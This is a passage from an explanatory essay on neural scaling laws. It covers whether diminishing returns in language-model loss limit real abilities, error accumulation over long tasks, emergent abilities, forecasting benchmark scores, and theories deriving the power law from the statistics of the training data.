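Some floors on the loss are temporary because they come from a shortage of either parameters or data. If a developer increases only one of the two, performance enters what Kaplan and colleagues call "a regime of diminishing returns", but increasing the other will lower the loss again. They estimate that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid these diminishing returns.

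### A shortfall against the forecast

In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern would reserve the phrase "diminishing returns" for this case. By that definition, the lab has seen no diminishing returns, because its model performed as forecast. A newspaper could also accurately report that the lab spent ten times as much for a 3.4 percent improvement.

A shortfall is also the only one of the four that would surprise the lab's researchers. When they approved the budget, they knew that marginal returns would fall and that the gain would be 0.067 nats, and they had already allowed for a floor. This is why premise 3 of the argument for interpretability, that diminishing returns are a real limit on what matters, does not follow from premise 2. The shape of the curve shows that improvement gets more expensive, but further evidence is needed to show that it is no longer worth the expense or that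 the method is failing.

Sumner's post cited a Bloomberg report that a large OpenAI model, called Orion internally, had missed its performance target. Gwern thought such reports mattered because they hinted at a real shortfall, but listed several things they might mean. Training could have broken down, or the model could have trained normally and still predicted text worse than expected. The developers might have increased compute only tenfold, compared with about a hundredfold for earlier generations. The loss might have been on target while benchmark scores stalled, or benchmark scores might have risen without users finding the model more useful. Only the first two explanations would make the loss higher than forecast for the compute actually used.

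Checking for a shortfall requires a forecast made in advance. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes one that OpenAI made for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the fitted curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on an internal collection of code.

The forecast also has to come from an accurate formula. When the Meta researchers extrapolated from a second set of runs to three larger models, the additive Chinchilla formula missed the measured losses by 5.2 percent on average, and their coupled formula missed by 0.7 percent. On a loss of 2.0, a 5.2 percent error is about 0.10 nats, which is more than our lab gained from its tenfold increase in compute. A lab using the wrong formula could therefore infer a shortfall that doesn't exist or miss a real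 one.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, accepts that the scaling laws have held and argues that they were never good news. Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought released in January 2025, makes the case in four steps:

1. In the 2020 compute law, the loss falls as C^(−0.05). If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The data required grows as the 11th power and the parameters as the 13th.
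2. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but those powers are rarely above 3. By that standard, a 20th power is very poor scaling.
3. The published graphs hide this. Both axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI clipped and rescaled them so that each line runs from corner to corner. The visible slope therefore says nothing about the exponent.
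4. The resulting models were impressive all the same. GPT-3 was a clear leap from GPT-2, and GPT-4 from GPT-3, at about 70 times the compute each time.

Ord resolves the paradox by noting that progress has been impressive over time but not per unit of resource. AI companies could greatly increase their spending, and they judged that the eventual benefits could justify bills thousands of times larger than any before.

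The point about the graphs is right, and readers can check it against the numbers on the axes. The 20th-power figure is less certain because it depends on measuring accuracy as the reciprocal of the total loss. Using the reciprocal of the reducible loss and the corrected Chinchilla exponent gives a power of 5.6. That is still above 3, so Ord's conclusion holds, though less strongly. The returns also look different under other measures, such as perplexity. In Ord's example, a million times the compute halves the loss from 6 to 3, but it cuts perplexity from about 403 to 20.

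The missing floor matters more when Ord extends the example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that each halving of the error "that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. If the remaining error is the reducible loss, each halving takes between 35 and 88 times as much compute under the three Chinchilla fits in the previous section. If it is the whole loss, the next halving would take it from 3 to 1.5, which is below even the floor of 1.7 that Kaplan and colleagues guessed, so no amount of compute would be enough.

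Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because their curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes. But a floor on the loss produces the same kind of bend, so the bend alone isn't evidence of a shortfall.

### Cheaper compute and more valuable results

One reply to Ord is that compute keeps getting cheaper. Gwern argues in comments at Econlib that returns to computation have plainly diminished, since the moon landings used less computation than a browser now uses to animate a tab icon, yet computers matter far more today than they did then.

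The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3 each year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4. At those rates, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy's investment stopped growing. When compute grows exponentially, a reducible loss that follows a power law in compute declines exponentially over time. With an exponent of 0.178, it would halve about every 2.7 years for as long as those trends lasted.

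This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that steady budgets would end progress, but it doesn't affect Ord's claim about returns per unit of resource. Ord already considers better algorithms in the essay, and argues that they lower the constant in the scaling law without improving its exponent.

The other reply is that people pay for a lower loss only because of what it lets them do. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, agrees with Ord about the returns, writing in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources put into it. But he also holds that the social and economic value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon. Ord's essay also notes that financial returns might grow faster than costs even while the technical measures improve slowly.

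Under the scaling law, this reply requires a strong assumption. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, so value grows as fast as compute only if each halving makes the model 49 times as valuable. The required increase is smaller if one counts dollars instead of operations and compute gets cheaper. Altman offers no measurement of value to compare with this requirement, and he has an obvious interest in the investment continuing.

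In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where Ord answered readers' questions, a participant asked for evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities. The simplest assumption is that a task twice as long is worth twice as much, because a human worker would charge for twice the hours. On that assumption, doubling the length of the tasks a model can handle does not justify more than doubling its cost, though the participant found the assumption implausible. Ord's *The Scaling Series* describes the break-even case, in which the length of the tasks AI agents can complete and the cost of doing them both triple each year, so the agents stay equally expensive relative to people. Whether a new model does better or worse than break-even depends on what it can do with its lower loss, which a scaling law for loss does not describe.

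## Whether small gains in loss are small gains in ability

Premise 3, that diminishing returns are a real limit on what matters, holds only if the model's abilities also improve more slowly when the loss improves more slowly. Some measures of ability do flatten along with the loss, but others rise steeply while the loss barely changes.

### Coding pass rates and training budgets

Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expressed the flattening in dollars. OpenAI had measured how often models of different sizes wrote correct programs for 23 problems and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. Lohn converted the results back into pass rates and compute into money, assuming GPT-4 cost $100 million to train.

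| Training budget | Programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion (extrapolated) | About 80% |
| $1 trillion (extrapolated) | Just over 91% |

The step from $10 million to $100 million adds ten percentage points. Multiplying the budget by another 10,000 adds only 17.

But by the time Lohn wrote, other developers had beaten the score that Lohn's trend predicted for a trillion dollars. They adapted GPT-4 instead of training a larger model, and reached 94.4 percent on the full benchmark from which OpenAI took its 23 problems. On Lohn's trend, matching that score through scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The curve therefore shows what extra training compute adds when people use the model in one fixed way, not the most they can get from a model.

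Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown fivefold per year since 2020. Lohn also saw signs that diminishing returns were already slowing the growth of the largest training runs, but that reading has not held up.

### Small errors over long tasks

Any score capped at 100 percent has to flatten as models approach the cap. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that scores on short tasks therefore understate progress, because much valuable work takes many steps in a row.

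Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and that one mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest feasible task:

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

For a success rate of 50 percent and p = 0.99, H is −0.6931/−0.01005, or about 69 steps. For p = 0.999, H is −0.6931/−0.0010005, or about 693 steps. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

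| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the task length H that a model can complete with 50 percent success is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles H. If H doubled every year, accuracy per step would rise from 0.99 to 0.995 to 0.9975, a gain of 0.005 in the first year and 0.0025 in the second. As Sinha and colleagues point out, task length can therefore grow exponentially while the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

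But that growth is over time, and developers have been increasing compute exponentially over the same period. If the error rate per step falls with compute C as C^(−a), the feasible task length grows only as C^a. Nobody has established the exponent for such errors, but if it were 0.178, as in the corrected Chinchilla fit, ten times the compute would make feasible tasks 1.5 times as long, and doubling their length would require 49 times the compute.

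Lohn's pass rates follow a similar pattern. A model that solves 74 percent of problems has an even chance of solving 2.3 in a row, and one that solves 91 percent has an even chance of solving about seven. The trillion-dollar model could thus handle a run three times as long for 10,000 times the money. Measuring ability by the length of a run removes the upper limit that a pass rate has, but it doesn't make compute any more productive. Whether a task twice as long is worth 49 times the compute is the same question of value that Ord and Altman disagree about.

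### How errors build up in practice

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

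All but the smallest model in each family were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains did not seem to diminish with size. The researchers did not try to fit a scaling law, since they had at most four sizes per family.

A model with a constant accuracy of 0.99 would have lasted 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen during the runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, apparently because the text had grown so long. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce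 the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost overcame the effect of length, but they still self-conditioned.

Training models to reason in writing before they answer did solve the problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that had learned this through reinforcement learning were as accurate after a record full of wrong answers as after a correct one. Reasoning also helped models handle many words in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not do four additions, while its reasoning version, R1, did more than 100. GPT-5 did 2,176 with at least 80 percent accuracy. These gains depended on a later training stage and on more computation per answer, so they don't show what a lower pretraining loss would achieve by itself.

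Adding up numbers is also much simpler than real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to 170 tasks in software, research and reasoning assembled by METR, an organization that tests AI abilities. METR defines a task's length as the time a human takes to do it. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each human-minute, its success rate has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task the agent can do with 80 percent success should then be about a third as long as the longest it can do with 50 percent success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

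Across models, though, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. A constant failure rate predicts 3.1 times. In 2026 Ord changed position, concluding that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion and shows that METR's curves can't establish whether the failure rate falls during a task. If each task had its own constant failure rate, some high and some low, the combined curve could look the same as if the failure rate fell during each task.

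In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps, which both versions of the task shared. Much of this drop came from the longer lists in the longer task's prompt. A developer who measures p on short tasks and raises it to a high power will therefore tend to overestimate success on long ones.

The decline also depends on the kind of work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 agent runs, found that success fell geometrically with task length, as the simple formula implies, but the rate of decline depended almost as much on the task's structure as on the model. Success fell fastest in a task where one wrong edit spoiled every later step.

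### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, a definition that the survey *Emergence* (2025) quotes. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near random guessing as models grow, then rise sharply. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding tasks as examples. If abilities appear this way, they are hard to predict from a smooth loss curve.

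Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only for an answer that is correct in full. If an answer has n tokens and the model's average loss on them is L, the probability of getting them all right is e^(−nL). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Loss per answer token | Typical chance of getting one token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
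|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 5.0% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 36.8% |

The loss falls by the same amount from each row to the next, but the first drop adds about one percentage point to the share of fully correct answers and the last adds 23. The arithmetic is the same as for long tasks, with tokens in place of steps. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.7 percent chance per question would probably score zero or one, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

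Much of the dispute is therefore about which metric to use, and both are legitimate. The loss on the answer's tokens is more useful for forecasting progress, because it changes smoothly. But someone who needs the product of two large numbers gets little from an answer with nine of its ten digits correct, so for them the ability does appear suddenly.

Some sharp jumps remain even under continuous metrics, according to studies cited in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). The review also describes an analysis of 34 transformers, in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when it formed induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise found that several continuous measures jumped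 together. These changes happened during the training of individual models, so they are only indirect evidence about jumps between small models and large ones.

### Predicting benchmark scores

A developer who wants to know what a lower loss will bring can try to forecast scores directly. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and related their average error rate on a set of tasks to their loss:

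Error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error rate from guessing, and the researchers fitted all three constants to their data. In this formula, each equal reduction in loss lowers the error rate by more than the one before.

Gadre and colleagues used models that took a twentieth of the compute to predict the average error of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 17 tasks. The predictions were within 3 percent of the true value for each of three training datasets. Predictions for individual tasks were less accurate, and were off by 26 to 82 percent for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations of a text. The relation between loss and error also depended on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to ability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, though models with equal loss can still differ in ability after later training.

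Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict partly because they depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option out of four a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. A forecaster would need to know how the probabilities of particular wrong options change with scale, and averaging over many questions doesn't remove that need.

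On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely in line with compute for about 90 percent of questions. Comparing that probability with those of the other options lowered the share to 40 percent. Switching from accuracy to a smoother score, the 2023 remedy for emergence, did not restore predictability, so it does not work for every kind of test.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving out the loss altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and fitted accuracy Q directly to compute, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing:

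−ln(Q) = A/C^α

They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school math problems). In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average. Methods that first predicted the loss and then converted it into accuracy were off by more than 4 points, because errors in the first prediction carried over into the second.

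Putting the direct law into the formula for long tasks gives H = −ln(s)·C^α/A. So if questions are independent, the number of questions a model can answer in a row without a mistake grows as a power of compute, even as its accuracy levels off near 100 percent.

Scaling laws for task scores have limits. Krajewski and colleagues excluded scores less than five points above guessing from theirs because those scores were too noisy. When they trained only on general web text, their models stayed at chance on math and code at every amount of compute they tested. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed published data and found that task scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that scores on some tasks plateau with scale and scores on others get worse. The paper presents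 a neural network that forecasts scores from the earlier course of training, which cut the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 to 1.99 percent.

Scores near zero were the hardest to forecast from, because they show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) got around this by giving the models help. They showed the model part of a worked solution in some tests and mixed its predictions with a stronger model's in others. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost nothing without it. The researchers fitted one law to model scale and amount of help together, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided accuracy.

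With this method, they used small models to predict the GSM8K accuracy of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the largest of them. The prediction was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 percent, while a standard law fitted to the same small models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and harder tests, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

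In June 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that people misread scaling laws. They said the laws predict perplexity, which hardly matters to users. Users care whether larger models gain new abilities, and they wrote that "emergence is not governed by any law-like behavior." They therefore saw no regularity that would justify confidence in further gains. They acknowledged in a footnote that emergent abilities would be predictable if someone found a metric that changed smoothly, but they thought such metrics were hard to find.

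Their distinction between loss and ability has held up well. Van Adrichem and colleagues also start from the premise that a lower loss does not reliably mean better performance on tasks. The broader claim that abilities follow no law looks weaker. Krajewski and colleagues found regularities in accuracy itself, and hinting provides the kind of smooth metric called for in the footnote, at least when worked solutions or a stronger model are available. The objection still applies to abilities that nobody has thought to test, since forecasting an ability requires a benchmark. A law fitted to past models also cannot guarantee that the trend will continue indefinitely.

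The objection also counts against premise 3. If a falling loss is weak evidence that abilities will keep growing, then a flattening loss curve is also weak evidence that their growth will slow or stop, because both inferences rely on the link between loss and ability that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

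## Explanations that trace the power law to the data

Researchers fitted the scaling laws to experimental results rather than deriving them from theory, so the fits don't explain why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. The explanation matters for premise 3 because a limit caused by poor network design might be removable, while one caused by the data might not be.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* describes the most popular suggestion, that the power law is already in the data. Text contains many things worth learning, but a few come up constantly and most hardly ever do. If a model learns the common ones first, those that remain are increasingly rare, and each new one it learns improves fewer predictions. Word frequencies are distributed this way. Under Zipf's law, the most common word in a typical English text occurs about twice as often as the second and three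 times as often as the third.

### A model built from separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a model that can be solved by hand. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into separate skills and pieces of knowledge, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy, and make three assumptions:

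- A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
- Well-trained networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks or datasets let them learn more.
- The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law.

Rank the quanta from most to least used, and let r be a quantum's rank. The share of tokens that need it is

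p(r) = r^(−(a+1)) / Z

where Z is the sum of r^(−(a+1)) over all ranks, so that the shares add up to 1. Assume that each token needs exactly one quantum, and that its expected loss is E + g before the network learns that quantum and E afterwards. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra g on every token that needs a later one:

L(n) = E + g × (the sum of p(r) over all r greater than n)

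An integral approximates the sum:

∫ r^(−(a+1)) dr from n to infinity = n^(−a)/a

The loss is therefore

L(n) = E + (g/aZ)·n^(−a)

which is a power law with a floor. For a numerical case, take a = 0.301, so that learning ten times as many quanta halves the reducible loss, and let E = 1.7 and g = 2.

| Quanta learned | Tokens that need an unlearned quantum | Loss | Tokens that need the last quantum learned |
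|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.7% | 2.53 | 1 in 78 |
| 100 | 21.2% | 2.12 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 1.91 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.3% | 1.81 | 1 in 630,000 |

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). The loss falls more slowly with data if a network needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it. In the table, the last quantum learned is about 20 times rarer in each row than in the row before, so learning ten times as many quanta takes about 20 times as much text. In general, n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the reducible loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), so the data exponent in this example would be 0.231.

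The evidence for this relation between the two exponents is weak. The corrected Chinchilla fit has a parameter exponent of 0.348. Under the relation, the data exponent should then be 0.258, but the fitted data exponent is 0.366. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from several earlier studies and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

The model offers an explanation for how abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. A network learns each quantum abruptly, but it learns thousands of them at different scales, so the average loss curve is smooth. The researchers demonstrated this on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly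 in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even in this tailor-made case, the measured exponents differed somewhat from the theoretical ones. For example, the loss fell over the course of training with an exponent of about 0.45, while the theory predicts 0.29.

### Looking for quanta inside a language model

Real text has no labels showing which skill each token needs, so Michaud and colleagues first looked at how the loss on individual tokens changed across the Pythia family of language models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it fell at several. This could mean that most tokens depend on many quanta, though the researchers acknowledge that it could also mean that learning is gradual and there are no quanta.

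They then searched for quanta using gradients. The gradient for a token lists how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that token. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million parameters predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped them into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients. Many but not all of the clusters matched recognizable skills. One contained cases where the model continued a numerical sequence. In another model, trained on short stories, a cluster contained commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

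If the theory is right, cluster size should also fall with rank as a power law, with an exponent 1 higher than the exponent for loss. The Pythia models' loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083, so the cluster exponent should be 1.083. The researchers measured 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and called this encouraging. But that measurement is consistent with any loss exponent from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes nearly every exponent anyone has fitted for language. On the researchers' artificial dataset, where the true cluster exponent was known to be 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. The expected value of 1.083 is also doubtful, because the 0.083 comes from fitting the Pythia losses without a floor, and including a floor nearly doubles the loss exponent.

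The clustering also assigns each token to a single quantum, although the loss curves suggested that predicting most tokens requires several. The clustering shows that some of a small model's behavior can be sorted into sensible skills, but it barely tests whether the frequencies of those skills produce the scaling law.

Interpretability research could provide a better test. Michaud and colleagues argue that if their hypothesis is correct, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, the skills it has learned. A researcher who also knew how often predicting the training text required a given skill could forecast when models would acquire it.

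### Learning by memorization

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same data exponent for a learner that only memorizes. Each training example is an item with a label. The learner recalls the label if it has seen the item before and otherwise fails, so its expected error after D examples is the probability that the next item is new:

Error = the sum over all r of p(r)·(1 − p(r))^D

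The factor (1 − p(r))^D is the probability that item r appeared in none of the D examples. Items much more frequent than 1/D have almost certainly appeared, and much rarer ones add little to the error, so most of the error comes from items with frequencies near 1/D. If the frequencies follow the power law above, the error falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

The shape of the learning curve depends on the data. If the data is a finite set of equally common items, the error falls exponentially, because the learner soon sees them all. If item frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error follows a power law with an exponent of 1. The exponents measured for large networks were below the 1/2 or 1 that older theories predict for models with a fixed number of parameters. Hutter conjectures that explaining the measured exponents requires data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rarer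 to learn. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data generated by layers of hidden rules, for which the error stays high and then drops around a particular dataset size.

Hutter calls the memorizing learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. It never generalizes from one item to a similar one, and neural networks are useful mostly because they can.

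### Dimensions and spectra

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suppose that a network represents its inputs as points on a smooth d-dimensional surface, or manifold, and that the right answer varies smoothly across it. More parameters let the network divide the surface into smaller regions and fit each one separately.

Take a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and cut it into N smaller cubes, one for each parameter. Each has a side of

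s = N^(−1/d)

If the network fits a linear approximation inside each cube of side s, the curvature it misses causes an error proportional to s². The reducible loss depends on the square of that error, so it scales as s⁴, or N^(−4/d). Halving the side of the cubes cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth, but it takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many in 4 dimensions and about a million times in 20.

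Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d from the distances between neighboring points in the trained networks' last hidden layer, and the scaling exponents were close to 4/d. Language models fitted less well, because their exponent of 0.076 corresponds to 53 dimensions and Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. They treat 4/d as a lower limit that the exponent can exceed if the data has some simpler structure, so this result is consistent with the theory, but the theory did not predict the exponent for language. The later exponent of about 0.35, from fits with a floor, makes the mismatch worse because it corresponds to only 11 or 12 dimensions.

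Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended this account to the amount of data and distinguished two kinds of scaling, both of which occur in a very large network trained on too little text. Adding text divides the surface more finely, and the exponent of this "resolution-limited" scaling depends on the data. Adding parameters mostly reduces random variation between networks. In this "variance-limited" scaling, the gap between the loss and its plateau shrinks in proportion to 1/(network width), whatever the data. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two always occur together, and that the resource in short supply has the data-dependent exponent.

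The data-dependent exponent can also come from the data's spectrum, which in a linear model lists how much the data varies along each of many independent directions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting a curve with polynomials. Training in effect fits the low-degree terms first, because they vary most, and uses the high-degree terms only for what is left over. If the variation along direction r is proportional to r^(−(a+1)), the total variation left after the first n directions falls as n^(−a), by the same integral as for quanta.

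In Bahri and colleagues' linear model, however, the parameter and data exponents both equal a. The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are much closer to this prediction than to the quantization model's. The fit that keeps all 245 runs gives 0.345 and 0.452, which agree with neither model.

Bahri and colleagues also varied the data for image classifiers. Switching to another set of images or adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, but merging the categories into broader ones did not. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels. On real images, though, its relation to the measured dimension was unclear. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), nobody knows how theories like these and Hutter's apply to large language models.

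### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, February 2026) presents a theory that predicts the data exponent of language models from measurements of text. The theory relies on two facts about language. More context makes the next token easier to predict, but each additional token of context helps less. Also, tokens that are far apart are only weakly related, so a model needs a lot of text to detect the relation.

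The first measured statistic, γ, describes how the uncertainty about the next token falls with the number n of preceding tokens. If H(n) is the entropy of the next token given those n tokens, and H(∞) is its limit, then

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

The second, β, describes how correlations fade with distance. (It is a property of the text, not the β in the Chinchilla formula.) For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers counted how much more or less often the two occur n positions apart than they would by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table, C(n), falls as

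C(n) ∝ n^(−β)

Counts from a sample of D tokens contain random noise of about 1/√D. A model can detect a relation at distance n only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, so the furthest distance it can use grows as

n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model has learned to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss comes from the context it can't yet use. That loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which gives

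L − H(∞) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

The data exponent is therefore γ/(2β), and the theory has no constant to adjust to the learning curves.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text from each collection, using networks large enough that only data limited the loss. The networks had about 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. They also trained LLaMA-style models on TinyStories.

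| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured on the first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured on the most points reported | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

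For TinyStories, doubling the usable context takes 2^(2 × 0.88) ≈ 3.4 times as much text and multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−0.325) ≈ 0.80. For WikiText, the factors are 3.7 and 0.83.

The predictions are good, and they distinguish the two datasets. But the measured exponent for TinyStories drifts below the predicted one as the fit includes larger datasets. The researchers expected the formula to fail once the usable context approached the longest passage a model could read.

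The proposed mechanism also implies that the loss at each context length n should follow the same curve once the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. In experiments, the curves for different context lengths did collapse onto one another, although the LLaMA-style models fitted better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, models learned to use the available context faster than the overall loss fell, as the derivation requires.

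The theory depends on neural networks more than its formula implies. Nobody can count every possible context, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models. For WikiText, the central estimate uses only three context lengths. Different network designs gave consistent values, which is some evidence that γ is a property of the text. The fits to the learning curves used the whole loss without subtracting a floor, so the exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 are not comparable with Chinchilla's 0.366.

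The larger uncertainty is whether the same mechanism limits current models, which no one has shown. The usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

### If the data sets the exponent

On all of these accounts, diminishing returns come from the task. A network improves more slowly as it grows because the patterns it has left to learn are rarer or finer, or depend on text further back. Any system that learns the common patterns first would slow down in the same way, and a researcher who understood the network perfectly might find no flaw to fix.

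A different data distribution would change the exponent, which is one reason researchers try pruning their datasets. In the quantization model, the loss falls faster when the frequencies of the quanta drop more steeply with rank, because fewer quanta then account for most of the text.

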